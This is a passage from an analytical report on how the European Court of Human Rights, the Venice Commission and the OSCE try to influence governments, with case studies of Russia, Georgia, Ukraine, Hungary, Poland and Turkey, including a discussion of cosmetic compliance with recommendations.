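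But disclosure requires only a public list of donors and amounts. Barring a group from polling stations doesn't inform voters about its finances. Neither does barring it from nominating members of prison monitoring boards, as Russia did in 2018. The word "agent" is also misleading, because the Russian definition did not require a group to act on its donor's behalf. Russian officials knew the word sounds bad. They objected when the European Court called their own representative the government's "agent", its standard term for a state's lawyer, and the Court agreed not to use it.

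Russia's treatment of foreign observers also undermines the argument about foreign influence. In 2026 Russia welcomed a record number of them, but a Russian group with a foreign grant could not send its members to watch the count.

In June 2022 the European Court ruled on similar grounds that the Russian law violated freedom of association, in response to complaints from 73 organisations, including the four Golos bodies. The court found that the terms "political activity" and "foreign funding" were too vague for a group to know whether the law covered it, and that the authorities had not given sufficient reason for creating a special status at all. Because any amount of foreign money could trigger the law, it also discouraged groups from accepting grants, especially for unpopular causes.

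### What did international bodies do for them?

The Court awarded the four Golos bodies €62,480 in total, which Golos considered less than its fines and other losses. Russia had ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe in March 2022 and decided not to carry out judgments that took effect after 15 March. Golos was still confident that Russia would one day return to the Convention and carry out the ruling. On 29 December 2021, before ruling, the Court had told Russia to suspend the dissolution of Memorial while it considered the case. Russia's Supreme Court refused, and the authorities struck International Memorial off the register of legal entities in April 2022. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, reports that the restrictions on the organisations that won the case have since expanded.

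Azerbaijan remains a member of the Council of Europe, so Mammadli's supporters had more ways to help him. PACE gave him its Václav Havel prize in 2014, while he was in prison, and the Council's Commissioner for Human Rights intervened in his case before the Court in 2015. This attention may have contributed to his pardon two years before the judgment, but it did not prevent his second arrest. After he was sentenced again, PACE's rapporteur for political prisoners called for his release, as she had that April.

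The judgment still has some value, because a reader who doubts Mammadli's lawyers can rely on judges who heard both sides, and a foreign ministry can no longer treat his first conviction as an ordinary tax case. But Hyde's account of why governments cooperate with observers depends on outsiders penalising bad behaviour, and Azerbaijan has reason to expect only a small penalty. Tahiti Infos' *Azerbaïdjan : un militant des droits humains condamné à 13 ans de prison* (2026) noted on the day of the sentence that the European Union has been courting Azerbaijan as a "reliable partner" for energy. Caucasian Knot reported that in November 2026 the Baku appeal court refused to re-examine the evidence or question witnesses.

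## How does the Venice Commission influence governments it cannot bind?

Governments keep asking the Venice Commission for advice, although its opinions bind nobody. Azerbaijan, by comparison, failed to carry out even a binding court judgment. Malan, Guasp Teschendorff and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the European Commission for Democracy through Law (Venice Commission)*, counted 682 opinions between 1995 and October 2021. Council of Europe member states requested 70 percent of them, and PACE requested just over a quarter.

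### From request to opinion

When a state asks the Venice Commission for an opinion, the request usually comes from the government of the day. That government may want help with a law it knows to be poor, or support in a quarrel with parliament or a rival party. Other state institutions can also ask. Groppi, in *Setting Standards on Judicial Councils*, describes a 2025 opinion on Spain that the president of the country's judicial council requested. Craig (2017), in *Transnational Constitution-Making*, explains in detail what happens after a request. He was the United Kingdom's substitute member of the Commission, so he knows the procedure from the inside and has some reason to defend it.

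When PACE requests an opinion that the government concerned did not ask for, the process can become more hostile. In 2012 PACE obtained five opinions on Russian laws, covering elections to the Duma, political parties, public assemblies, extremism and the Federal Security Service. Russia let the Commission's experts visit after some delay and then argued heatedly with them in Venice.

The Commission assigns each request to a working group of about four to six members, known as rapporteurs. It picks them for their expertise and whether they have time to meet the deadline, and any member can volunteer. Normally each rapporteur writes a separate report. An official from the secretariat in Strasbourg combines these into a draft, which the group amends until everyone agrees. Writing separately should make it harder for one rapporteur to steer the others, but combining the reports gives the official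 considerable influence. Malan and colleagues recommended more openness about how the Commission chooses rapporteurs.

The rapporteurs usually visit the country for a few days to meet judges and civil society groups and to question officials about provisions that concern the rapporteurs. The Commission needs the government's consent to enter, but Craig reports that governments normally give it, even when someone else requested the opinion. Officials do not see the rapporteurs' preliminary draft before the visit. Craig argues that if they did, they would spend the visit bargaining over the wording and would not mention problems that the draft had missed.

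After the visit, the rapporteurs finish the draft and send it to all members two weeks before the plenary session. The government normally receives it slightly earlier. At the plenary, its representatives can dispute the draft's facts, legal interpretation or recommendations. If an objection is sound, the rapporteurs can rewrite the passage the same day. The Commission publishes the opinion once the plenary adopts it.

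### Urgent opinions and Georgia's foreign-influence law

A parliament can pass a law well within the three months or so between plenary sessions, so the Commission can issue an urgent opinion and ask the next plenary to endorse it. By October 2021 it had issued only 19 of these, but they were becoming more common.

Even this procedure can finish too late to influence a vote, as it did with Georgia's 2024 law on foreign influence. On 15 April, PACE's president requested an opinion, according to the Venice Commission's *Georgia* (2024). The rapporteurs completed it by 21 May. They strongly recommended that Georgia repeal the law in its current form, because its flaws would harm freedom of association and expression, privacy, participation in public affairs and protection against discrimination. But parliament had already adopted the law. It had ignored a call from PACE's president to wait for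 the opinion, according to European Interest's *Venice Commission strongly recommends repealing the Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence*.

Salome Kurasbediani, a member of parliament for the ruling Georgian Dream party, told reporters the same day that the opinion lacked substantiated legal arguments and contained biased political assessments, according to Imedi's *Ruling Georgian Dream party criticises Venice Commission's conclusion on transparency law* (2024). The rapporteurs did go beyond the text of the law, and their regret that parliament had passed it despite the concerns of large sections of the population is partly a political judgment. But their main objections concern rights that Georgia has promised to protect, and the full Commission endorsed the opinion in June.

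PACE's two rapporteurs for Georgia immediately used the opinion to urge the ruling majority not to override the president's veto of the law. PACE reported that the rapporteurs' Georgian counterparts had asked for "authoritative legal arguments" and now had them. The majority kept the law anyway and added a harsher one in 2025.

### What gives an opinion weight

Three years earlier, Georgian Dream had taken the Commission's advice. Opposition parties were boycotting parliament after the October 2020 election, and the government wanted to change the election code. The Commission and ODIHR made four key recommendations in a joint urgent opinion on 30 April 2021, and Georgian Dream and several opposition parties then revised the draft together. In a second opinion on 18 June, the two bodies found that the revised draft reflected significant elements of their advice, including a two-thirds vote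 in parliament for choosing senior election officials, according to 1TV's *Venice Commission publishes opinion on Election Code revised amendments*. Georgian Dream stood to gain from approval in 2021 because it needed its opponents to accept the rules and return to parliament. To win approval in 2024, it would have had to give up a law that burdened groups critical of the government.

Other organisations can give governments a stronger reason to follow the Commission's opinions. Malan and colleagues record that the European Union has referred to the opinions in accession talks with Albania and Turkey, and that the International Monetary Fund has made them a condition for lending to countries such as Ukraine. The Commission's advice then matters to finance ministers as well as lawyers, but only while the government wants the loan or the membership.

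Courts can also give the Commission's advice legal force. The European Court of Human Rights has referred to the Commission's work and can ask it for an amicus curiae brief, in which a non-party gives a court legal information. One such brief was before the Commission's December 2025 plenary, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission plenary underway*. Such briefs are not binding, but if the judges adopt a brief's reasoning in a judgment against a state, that state has a legal duty to comply with the judgment.

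The Commission's links with the EU's Court of Justice are looser. The Commission treats the court's case law as one of its sources of European standards, and the court appoints liaison officers to the council that oversees the Commission's work with judges.

National constitutional courts asked for most of the 47 briefs that the Commission had produced by October 2021. In 2016, for example, Moldova's Constitutional Court asked for advice on the state's right to recover money from judges. The Commission explains how international law and other countries deal with the question, and leaves the national judges to decide whether the law is constitutional. The brief can protect the judges a little, since a government that attacks the ruling also has to explain why the comparison is wrong.

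Opponents and journalists cannot change a law, but they can compare it with the Commission's recommendations. In Ukraine, Kyiv Post's *Venice Commission urges appointment of Constitutional Court judges with foreigners’ help* reported that parliament had ignored the Commission's earlier advice and left it out of a bill on the Constitutional Court. That advice later became one of the Commission's clearest successes.

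### How Ukraine changed the selection of its constitutional judges

On 27 October 2020, Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down important parts of the country's anti-corruption legislation. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked the Venice Commission for an urgent opinion. The Commission replied that the court "cannot be 'punished' for its decisions", but that the court's work could improve, according to Ukrinform's *Venice Commission recommends reforming Ukraine’s Constitutional Court*. In December 2020 and March 2021, the Commission recommended choosing the court's judges through a competition, and in March it also called for foreign experts and civil society to take part. Parliament did not act on this advice.

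The situation changed in June 2022, when the EU made Ukraine a candidate for membership. The reforms it required included a selection procedure for constitutional judges that followed the Venice Commission's recommendations. That August, members of parliament introduced a bill to create an Advisory Group of Experts, which would assess judicial candidates' integrity and professional competence. Ukrainian institutions would choose three of its members and international partners the other three.

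The Commission published an urgent opinion that found the bill went "a long way" towards meeting its earlier advice. Parliament passed the law on 13 December 2022. But the Commission's plenary declined to support the urgent opinion, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Venice Commission publishes conclusions on draft law on Constitutional Court reform* reported, and the final version, published on 19 December, was much more critical. Under the law, the expert group had six members and needed four votes to decide, so its three international experts could not reach a decision without a Ukrainian vote. The Commission asked for a seventh, international member, which would give the international experts four of the seven votes. It also wanted the group's assessments to be binding, so that nobody could appoint a candidate who had failed.

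Parliament then prepared amendments, which the Commission reviewed in 2023. Babel's *The Venice Commission made a conclusion regarding the draft law* reported that the draft contained "significant improvements" but did not add a seventh member. Instead, the draft gave the international experts a decisive vote to address the risk of deadlock.

| What the Commission wanted | Law of December 2022 | Draft amendments of 2023 |
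|---|---|---|
| An expert group that assesses candidates | Yes | Yes |
| No appointment after a failed assessment | No | Yes |
| International experts able to prevail in a split vote | No | Yes, through a decisive vote |
| A seventh, international member | No | No |

The Advisory Group held its first official meeting on 12 November 2023. Two years later, its chair asked the Commission for an opinion on draft laws that would change the selection process again, according to the Venice Commission's *Ukraine* (2025). The reform had created an institution with its own reason to consult the Commission when parliament wanted to change the rules.

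The same Ukrainian president and parliament that disregarded the Venice Commission's advice in 2021 adopted much of it once EU membership depended on doing so. This is good evidence that the EU's condition mattered more than the Commission's persuasion. Russia's full-scale invasion may also have contributed by making membership far more valuable to Ukraine. But the EU could not easily have set such a precise condition without the Commission, which supplied the details and then checked the drafts against them.

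The episode also shows a weakness in the urgent procedure. When members of parliament voted on 13 December, the only opinion they had on the bill was largely favourable, and the Commission withdrew much of that support within a week.

### Where the standards come from

The Venice Commission draws on a wider mixture of standards than ODIHR. It treats the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court's case law as "hard law", which binds the Council of Europe's members. It also relies on "soft law", such as recommendations and guidelines, which carry weight but are not binding. Where several arrangements would be acceptable, such as a presidential or a parliamentary system, the Commission leaves the choice to the state and advises on what would work there.

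Some of this soft law comes from the Commission itself. The Commission compiles extracts from its earlier opinions by subject, such as freedom of association, and rapporteurs use these compilations when they write new opinions. Craig values the compilations because they help the Commission treat countries alike. But through them, a suggestion made to one country can become a standard for judging another, although no government ever agreed to it.

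In 2015 the legal scholar Maartje de Visser raised a related objection, that the Commission was extending Europe's "common constitutional heritage" from broad principles to the details of how states apply them. She warned that governments might feel unduly restricted and become less willing to follow its advice. She also criticised "gratuitous inconsistencies" between opinions and wanted firmer procedures, including a compulsory visit, after which governments would have a right to comment on the draft.

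Craig answers one critic of the Commission by objecting that she examined only four of its opinions. He adds that a principle without detail can justify almost any arrangement, and that states come to the Commission because they want something specific. This is a good answer for governments that asked for advice, but a weaker one for those that PACE referred to the Commission against their will.

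In March 2016 the Commission set out many of its standards in the Rule of Law Checklist, which contains detailed questions for assessing how far a country respects the rule of law. PACE endorsed the checklist the following year and decided to use it systematically. The Commission adopted an updated version in December 2025, citing technological change, the decline of the rule of law and the growing influence of private companies (Venice Commission, 2025).

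This time the Commission consulted governments, constitutional courts, academics and civil society groups, among others. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers then endorsed the updated checklist. The endorsement partly answers the objection that the Commission writes its own rules, because the Committee of Ministers represents the governments to which the standards apply. In April 2026 a PACE committee proposed using the checklist in PACE's monitoring of individual countries and in its follow-up to election observation.

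Agreement on a checklist doesn't settle what its terms mean. *Patchwork turned Principle?* (de Vries, 2026) points out that the new version of the checklist links academic freedom to the rule of law without defining academic freedom. Readers must infer its meaning from the sources the Commission cites, and a government under criticism will probably interpret those sources differently from its critics.

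### Government appointees and the American departure

Because governments appoint the Commission's members, Malan and colleagues recommended that a panel review candidates and give states a confidential opinion on their suitability. They also suggested limiting the positions members can hold at home. States would still make the final decision, so the panel could embarrass a government that nominated a loyal official but could not block the appointment.

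A government that dislikes the Commission can also leave it, and President Donald Trump decided that the United States would do so. His memorandum of 7 January 2026 covers 66 organisations and agreements and follows a review he ordered in February 2025. According to Farand (2026), in *US presidency*, the administration considers these bodies "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful" to American sovereignty, freedoms and prosperity. The complaint about sovereignty is hard to apply to a body whose advice the United States was free to ignore. Marta Cartabia, the Commission's president, said she regretted the decision.

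The financial loss from the American withdrawal is probably modest, because states outside the Council of Europe contribute at a third of the normal rate. The loss of expertise and backing may matter more. David Kaye, the American member, was one of the four rapporteurs on Georgia's foreign-influence law. In Craig's view, the United States had joined to support an organisation it saw as helping to keep democracies stable, rather than for advice or prestige. Governments the Commission criticises can now point out that Washington has withdrawn that support.

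### How often governments follow the advice

Commission insiders have tended to be optimistic about its influence. Gianni Buquicchio, a former president of the Commission, and his colleague Simona Granata-Menghini wrote that states that request an opinion usually follow it, in part or in full. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a German law professor and former constitutional judge, called this view "probably too optimistic" in 2014, after examining the outcomes of a sample of opinions from 2009 to mid-2012. Some governments had followed the advice fully or partly. Others had abandoned their plans or not yet finished them, and some had gone ahead while ignoring most of the advice.

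Hoffmann-Riem found that governments were much less likely to comply when another body had requested the opinion. Powerful states were harder to influence, and EU support helped where a government had reason not to offend the EU. Part of the difference between willing and unwilling governments comes from which laws they choose to submit. If a government submits eight laws it is happy to amend and holds back two it wants to keep, it can build a perfect record of compliance without the Commission persuading it of anything important.

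Craig doubts that governments ask the Commission for opinions merely for show. A request exposes a law to close analysis and brings foreign experts into contact with the law's critics, and he expects the embarrassment of ignoring an opinion to outweigh the credit for requesting it. That embarrassment depends on somebody noticing, and the Commission has no systematic way of recording whether states act on its recommendations, so a government that quietly drops them may never be asked about it. Hoffmann-Riem proposed requiring states that request opinions to report on what they did with them, and Craig supports the idea.

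Malan and colleagues also recommended a system for monitoring compliance, but thought the Commission should design it with the member states to avoid damaging relations with them. Their evidence is stronger on the Commission's reputation than on its effects, because many of the 120 people they interviewed worked closely with it. They acknowledge that this may have made the answers too favourable.

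Hoffmann-Riem points out that the Commission has no direct influence on the conditions in which officials apply a law. Better records would therefore still leave a gap if they covered only changes to legislation.

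## Did Hungary, Poland and Turkey change their laws in substance or only on paper?

Hungary, Poland and Turkey all changed rules after the Venice Commission criticised them, but in each country some of the criticised powers remained. Part of this was cosmetic compliance, which means changing the text of a law to meet a recommendation while keeping the effect that the Commission objected to. A government's intent is hard to prove, and it is easier to establish whether officials can still do what they could do before the change.

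The idea comes from research on the European Union. *Defying the Commission* (Bátory, 2016) examines disputes over the rule of law in France, Hungary and Romania. The title refers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can take governments to court. Bátory argues that the three governments practised "symbolic and/or creative compliance", appearing to follow the rules without giving up their original aims. Roughly, a symbolic response is a gesture that changes little, while a creative one changes the law but achieves the original aim in another way.

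In 2012 Hungary lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, and that November the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was unlawful discrimination. Parliament then raised the age, so the law complied, but the authorities had already filled many of the senior posts, and many of the retired judges took compensation instead of returning.

Bátory also argues that these strategies can work because an amended law lets the European Commission close an expensive dispute without admitting defeat. Di Gaetano (2023) likewise treats creative compliance as a deliberate strategy. The Venice Commission has no court case to settle, but it is also under some pressure to welcome improvements if it wants governments to keep consulting it.

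### Hungary: the head of the National Judicial Office

Two laws passed in 2011 put a new National Judicial Office in charge of running Hungary's courts. Parliament elected the office's president for nine years by a two-thirds majority, and the president nominated judges to all courts except the Kúria (the supreme court) and the Constitutional Court. The first president was Tünde Handó. According to The Orange Files' *The National Judicial Office*, her husband, József Szájer, was a founding member of Fidesz and had chaired the committee that drafted the new constitution.

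Foreign minister János Martonyi asked the Venice Commission for an opinion, and its delegation met Handó in Budapest in February 2012. The opinion, adopted in March, found that the reform as a whole "threatens the independence of the judiciary" and that no other European country had such a system, as the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (2012) and other Hungarian groups noted. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe* (2012) highlighted the opinion's criticism of the "extraordinary concentration of power" in one person.

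Parliament amended the laws on 2 July 2012. The changes limited the president's term, allowed courts to review some of her decisions and gave some of her powers to the National Judicial Council, a body of judges that supervises the office. These included the power to order fast-track proceedings in cases of public interest, according to EUbusiness' *Hungary amends judicial law after EU criticism*. In October the Venice Commission published a second opinion, this time at PACE's request. The Council of Europe announced that its experts had welcomed the amendments as a "commendable step in the right direction", although the Commission still thought the president's powers too wide.

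In Hungary, judges ranked the candidates for a judicial post, and the president of the National Judicial Office could choose someone lower on the list. The amending bill required her to get the National Judicial Council's consent to do this, which was close to what her critics wanted. But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, pointed out that she could also declare the competition unsuccessful, so if the council refused her candidate, she could cancel the whole procedure and the refusal would have no effect. The group argued that the government was treating the Venice Commission's objections to the system as objections to individual clauses.

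| Criticised in 2012 | What changed by the end of 2013 | What the president could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Few checks on appointments | Council's consent needed to depart from the judges' ranking | Cancel the competition |
| Power to move cases to another court | Written into the constitution in March 2013, then removed later that year | Nothing, since the power was gone |
| Long term and election by parliament | Term limited | Serve nine years without ever needing judges' votes |

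The second row shows a substantive change, though it took two attempts. When parliament put the power to move cases into the constitution, the UN human rights office warned, in a statement that Pressenza reprinted, that this could strengthen the president's already extensive powers. Parliament removed the power after further pressure from European institutions, so politicians could no longer use it to get a sympathetic court for a particular trial.

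The appointment power caused problems for years. By 2019 the council had found that Handó had repeatedly broken the law on recruiting and promoting judges, including by cancelling competitions without adequate reasons. Amnesty International's *A Constitutional Crisis in the Hungarian Judiciary* (2019) describes a council that could document these breaches but could not make her cooperate. The council asked parliament to dismiss her, but the ruling majority refused on 11 June 2019. She left that November, more than a year before her term ended, because parliament had elected her to the Constitutional Court.

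In 2023 the government strengthened the council again, hoping to unlock EU money. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Assessment of the Judicial Reform* (2023) found gaps in this reform too. The council gained a right to consent to the office's regulations, but no transitional rules guaranteed that it could use this right. A third of parliament could also keep the president of the Kúria in office indefinitely by blocking the election of a successor.

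### Hungary since the April 2026 election

During the 2026 campaign, Péter Magyar promised to remove senior officials Fidesz had installed, whom he called puppets. They included György Senyei, Handó's successor. After winning a two-thirds majority, Magyar gave them until 31 May to resign, but none did (Diószegi-Horváth 2026, *Nem örülnek a bírák, hogy az új kormány rájuk lőcsölné vezetőik eltávolítását*).

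On 13 July Hungary's parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment to the constitution by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. According to 24.hu's *Véget ér Sulyok Tamás államfői megbízatása* (2026), a single sentence in the amendment ended President Tamás Sulyok's term. For the heads of the Kúria, the supreme court, and the judicial office, the amendment instead allowed judges to start a recall. The published draft also cut both terms from nine years to six and ruled out reappointment.

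Judges did not welcome the recall plan. One calculated that it would need 1,800 signatures, two-thirds of Hungary's 2,700 judges, according to Népszava's *Nem lelkesednek a bírók* (2026). The same judge feared that if only 500 people signed, the recall would fail and the signatories would suffer for it. Magyar replied that it would take only two-thirds of the judges who voted, so 600 votes would be enough if 900 took part. Parliament still had to pass a law with the details. The judges' association Res Iudicata objected that recall would force judges to make a political decision, when their profession requires them to stay out of politics.

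The judges' fear of reprisals is good evidence that the office still had most of the power criticised in 2012. The amendment dealt mainly with how long its president serves and who can remove him, rather than with the criticised power over judges' careers. Senyei was among the officials who kept their posts after the amendment passed, according to Népszava's *Fékek, ellensúlyok és hármas alá*.

The new government's methods also drew criticism. It published the draft on 22 June and allowed five days for comments, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for ordinary bills, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026). The government called the matter urgent and promised wider consultation on a new constitution. In its explanatory memorandum, it described the measures as transitional steps to restore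 the rule of law, according to Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026).

Sulyok asked the Venice Commission for help on 29 May, and its rapporteurs visited Budapest in late October to discuss the amendment. Balázs Hidvéghi, a Fidesz politician, told them that the government had broken the rule of law by removing its opponents through retroactive rules. In Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), he says the Commission has considerable authority in European politics and expects a critical opinion to have a significant political effect in Hungary. Eörsi (2026), in *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát*, points out that Fidesz ignored the Commission's opinions while in government. Hidvéghi may still be right about retroactive rules, and the Commission's earlier criticism of Fidesz makes it harder for Magyar's government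 to dismiss the Commission as partisan.

### Poland: the Constitutional Tribunal

Poland's Law and Justice party won the October 2015 election and immediately clashed with the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down laws. The outgoing parliament had chosen five new judges for it, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament met. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five, and the new parliament chose five of its own. The Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had validly filled three of the seats but not the other two.

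In December 2015 Poland's new parliamentary majority changed the Constitutional Tribunal's procedure. Most major cases now needed 13 of its 15 judges and a two-thirds majority, and the Tribunal had to hear cases in the order they arrived. Foreign minister Witold Waszczykowski asked the Venice Commission for an opinion. In March 2016 the Commission concluded that these rules together could paralyse the Tribunal, and called on the government to publish the judgment in which the Tribunal had just struck them down. The government refused and rejected the opinion as one-sided.

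A new Polish law in July 2016 met several of the objections. It reduced the quorum to 11 judges, restored decisions by simple majority and allowed some exceptions to the rule that cases be heard in the order they arrived. But it also let four judges delay a decision for up to six months, and it required the Tribunal's president to apply to the prime minister to have judgments published. The prime minister was already refusing to publish one.

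In its second opinion, in October, the Commission recognised the improvements but found that the new rules would still obstruct the Tribunal. The government declined to send anyone to the plenary session that adopted the opinion. When the Tribunal's president retired that December, Law and Justice installed its own choice, and the quorum mattered much less because the party no longer expected the Tribunal to oppose it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that a panel including one of the wrongly appointed judges was not a "tribunal established by law".

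### Poland: the disciplinary chamber

Law and Justice also created a Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court, with the power to punish and suspend judges. Its members were nominated by the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges in Poland. Other judges used to elect the 15 judges on this council, but since 2018 parliament had elected them. In a joint urgent opinion with Council of Europe officials in January 2020, the Venice Commission recommended that judges again elect the council's 15 judges. It also recommended changing the chamber's composition and reducing its powers so that it became an ordinary part of the court.

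EU courts and money had more effect than this advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work, and fined it €1 million a day when it did not comply. The EU also withheld money from its pandemic recovery fund. It had achieved faster results in 2018, when it stopped a law that lowered the retirement age of Poland's Supreme Court judges. EUobserver notes that the EU never acted as decisively against Hungary. Hernández (2024) describes both countries' conduct towards the EU as "defiant non-compliance", which included ignoring warnings and refusing to carry out judgments. She treats this as a deliberate strategy, not the result of lacking the resources to comply.

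In July 2022 Poland abolished the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber, over which the EU was fining it, but kept the system for nominating judges. For the new Chamber of Professional Responsibility, officials drew 33 Supreme Court judges by lot, and the president chose 11 of them. The draw made it harder to fill the chamber with loyalists, but the pool included judges nominated by the criticised National Council of the Judiciary, and parliament still chose that council's judicial members.

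The change did help some judges. The old chamber suspended Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge and critic of the government, in November 2020, and the new chamber allowed him to return to work two years later.

### Why Poland's next government could not repair the courts

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 and asked the Venice Commission for help reversing these changes. Its justice minister, Adam Bodnar, submitted a bill under which judges would again elect the judicial members of the National Council, as the Commission had recommended in 2020. The bill also barred judges appointed since 2018 from standing for election, and the Commission objected to excluding all of them regardless of their individual circumstances. Parliament removed the exclusion in the summer of 2024.

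President Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. The Tribunal's leaders owed their positions to the changes the Commission had criticised in 2016, so the earlier reform now protected the later ones. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda in August 2025, also had Law and Justice's support, and Tusk's coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto.

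Bodnar also asked what Poland could do about the thousands of judges nominated since 2018. In October 2024, the Commission advised against cancelling all the appointments by law without individual assessment, though it accepted that an independent body could review similar cases in groups. Some of Tusk's supporters wanted to act faster. Delay also carries a risk, because a ruling by a judge whose appointment is doubtful can harm people who had no part in the dispute. But if parliament could dismiss thousands of judges at once, the next majority could do the same.

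The EU released Poland's money in early 2024 based on the government's plans and first steps, before the main laws had changed. Tusk's government had passed little more legislation on the judicial council than its predecessor, but unlike its predecessor it was willing to change the law. A record of results alone would miss that difference.

### Turkey: reviewing dismissals and ignoring an opinion

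After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkey's government declared a state of emergency and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree. The decrees listed names and gave no individual reasons. In December 2016 the Venice Commission criticised the dismissals and supported a proposal from the Council of Europe's Secretary General for a special body to examine each case. The body had to be independent, look at specific evidence, give reasons and be able to reinstate people, and its decisions had to be open to court review.

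In January 2017 Turkey created an Inquiry Commission on the State of Emergency Measures, which appeared to match much of this description. But the government chose five of its seven members, and the body that oversees judges chose the other two. The commission decided cases on paper, without hearing the applicants or witnesses. Applicants often did not know what evidence the state held against them, so they had to guess what to disprove.

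In June 2017, in *Köksal v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a dismissed teacher's complaint because he had not yet applied to the new Inquiry Commission, which did not begin accepting applications until July. The Court then turned away thousands of similar complaints for the same reason. It had practical grounds, since it could not itself examine the evidence against every dismissed teacher and police officer. It also left open the possibility of reviewing the remedy later.

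The Inquiry Commission finished its work in January 2023. By its own count, it had received 127,292 applications and granted 17,960, or about 14 percent. That rate alone doesn't show bias, because nobody knows how many dismissals were justified. The commission's procedure and the years people spent waiting without their jobs are better evidence that the review was weak. Rejected applicants had to go through designated administrative courts in Ankara, then higher courts and the Constitutional Court, before they could return to the European Court of Human Rights.

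The Turkish government also kept much of the criticised power. When the state of emergency ended in July 2018, a new law let state institutions dismiss employees over alleged links to terrorist groups for another three years. The review gave almost 18,000 applicants a remedy but did little to prevent further dismissals.

Turkey did not make even this kind of concession over its constitution. In January 2017 its parliament approved amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave the president control of the cabinet, wide powers to issue decrees and more influence over judicial appointments. PACE's monitoring committee asked for an opinion, and in March the Venice Commission judged the amendments a dangerous step backwards that risked leading to an authoritarian and personal regime. It also thought the state of emergency prevented a properly democratic vote on them.

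The government dismissed the opinion as political and held the referendum on 16 April as planned. About 51 percent of voters approved the amendments. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had little reason to compromise, because the reform was meant to concentrate power. Creating the Inquiry Commission was a much smaller concession, and it also kept complaints out of an international court.

### Counting recommendations

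A count of how many recommendations a government has met would be a simple way to track all this, but it can mislead. Suppose the head of a judicial office fills 100 posts a year. In 20 cases she passes over the candidate whom judges ranked first and appoints her own choice. An expert body recommends that the government:

1. publish the reasons for each appointment
2. allow candidates to appeal
3. shorten her term
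4. require a judges' council to approve any departure from the ranking
5. stop her from cancelling competitions without the council's consent.

The government accepts the first four. The next year she again asks to pass over 20 first-ranked candidates. The council approves five and refuses 15, and she cancels the competitions it refused to let her decide that way.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
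| Recommendations met | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| First-ranked candidates kept out | 20 | 20 |
| Her own choices appointed | 20 | 5 |
| Posts left empty | 0 | 15 |

The government can truthfully report that it has met 80 percent of the recommendations, yet she keeps out as many of the judges' preferred candidates as before. Giving the fifth recommendation more weight would help only if someone had noticed in advance that the fourth depended on it. The table also shows a real improvement, because she can no longer install her own candidate whenever she likes. She could regain that power by rerunning the cancelled competitions until the result suited her, or by filling the empty posts with temporary transfers.

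A better assessment would start by describing the criticised power as an action, such as "an official can keep a candidate off the bench against the judges' wishes". The assessor would then list every legal way of doing this and check whether each now needs the consent of someone the official does not control. The assessor should also count how often the official uses the power, because a law can look sound and still fail in practice. That count can mislead too, because candidates who expect to be blocked may stop applying. If ten out of 20 such candidates do so, the official will block only ten and will appear more restrained.

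This method takes more work than checking a list, and assessors may disagree about which action a recommendation was meant to stop. They would also have to check again after the reform, because a government can block the action under one law and allow it under another.

### The governments' defence and the value of partial change

The governments could make a reasonable case. Hungary could say that it had asked for advice, hosted the experts and amended the law within four months of their opinion. The Venice Commission (2012) thanked the Hungarian authorities for their "excellent co-operation" in organising its second visit. Poland's ministers argued that the previous majority had started the dispute over the Tribunal, which was partly true, since the Tribunal rejected two of that majority's five appointments. They also pointed out that politicians help to choose judges in Germany and Spain.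 Turkey had suffered a violent coup attempt and could argue that ordinary courts would have taken years to deal with so many dismissals.

The comparison with other countries is the most interesting of these arguments because European standards allow different systems, but similar rules can have different effects. Spain's parliament also elects the judges on its judicial council, but it needs a three-fifths majority, which normally forces the main parties to agree. Poland's rules let a governing party with a simple majority choose the judicial members alone if a first vote failed. A government under criticism has reason to compare one clause at a time, which misses this difference.

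Partial change can also be valuable. People got their jobs back in Turkey, and Hungarian officials lost the power to choose a court for a particular case. Pressure sometimes made a government drop a plan. *Orbán’s Cat and Mouse Game* (Zgut-Przybylska, 2019) reports that Hungary indefinitely postponed a separate system of administrative courts in 2019 while the EU was preparing legal action, but it also urges the EU to stop accepting symbolic compliance.

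Outsiders who reward a partial change as if it were complete may lose the means to ask for the rest. A lender could reduce this risk by paying in stages and holding back the last payment until the criticised official has lost the power in practice. Governments might then offer fewer cosmetic changes, but some would probably offer nothing, leaving the people a partial change would have helped worse off.

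A weak institution can also become more useful when the government changes. Hungary's National Judicial Council could not remove Handó in 2019. On 2 December 2026 it refused to accept Kúria president András Varga Zs.'s report on his appointments, objecting that he had filled senior posts without open competitions. Six of its 14 elected members then asked Hungary's new president to consider starting Varga's removal, according to 444's *Bírók kérik az államfőt, hogy vizsgálja meg Varga Zs. András kúriai elnök* (2026). Haász's *Rendkívüli teljes kúriai ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András* (2026) reports that the next day Varga called an extraordinary meeting of the Kúria's judges and asked them to come in their robes.

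## How can one state's veto weaken the OSCE's monitors?

The governments that ODIHR criticises also help decide its budget and leadership. Because the OSCE decides by consensus, any government that dislikes ODIHR's reports can obstruct the office, even if it never has to receive observers.

The rule does not apply to individual missions. Once a state has sent an invitation, ODIHR decides whether to observe, in what format and what to write, and no state can veto the report. But the states must all agree on the decisions in this table, and each decision expires and has to be agreed again.

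| Decision | How often | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Every year | Monthly payments continue at the last approved level |
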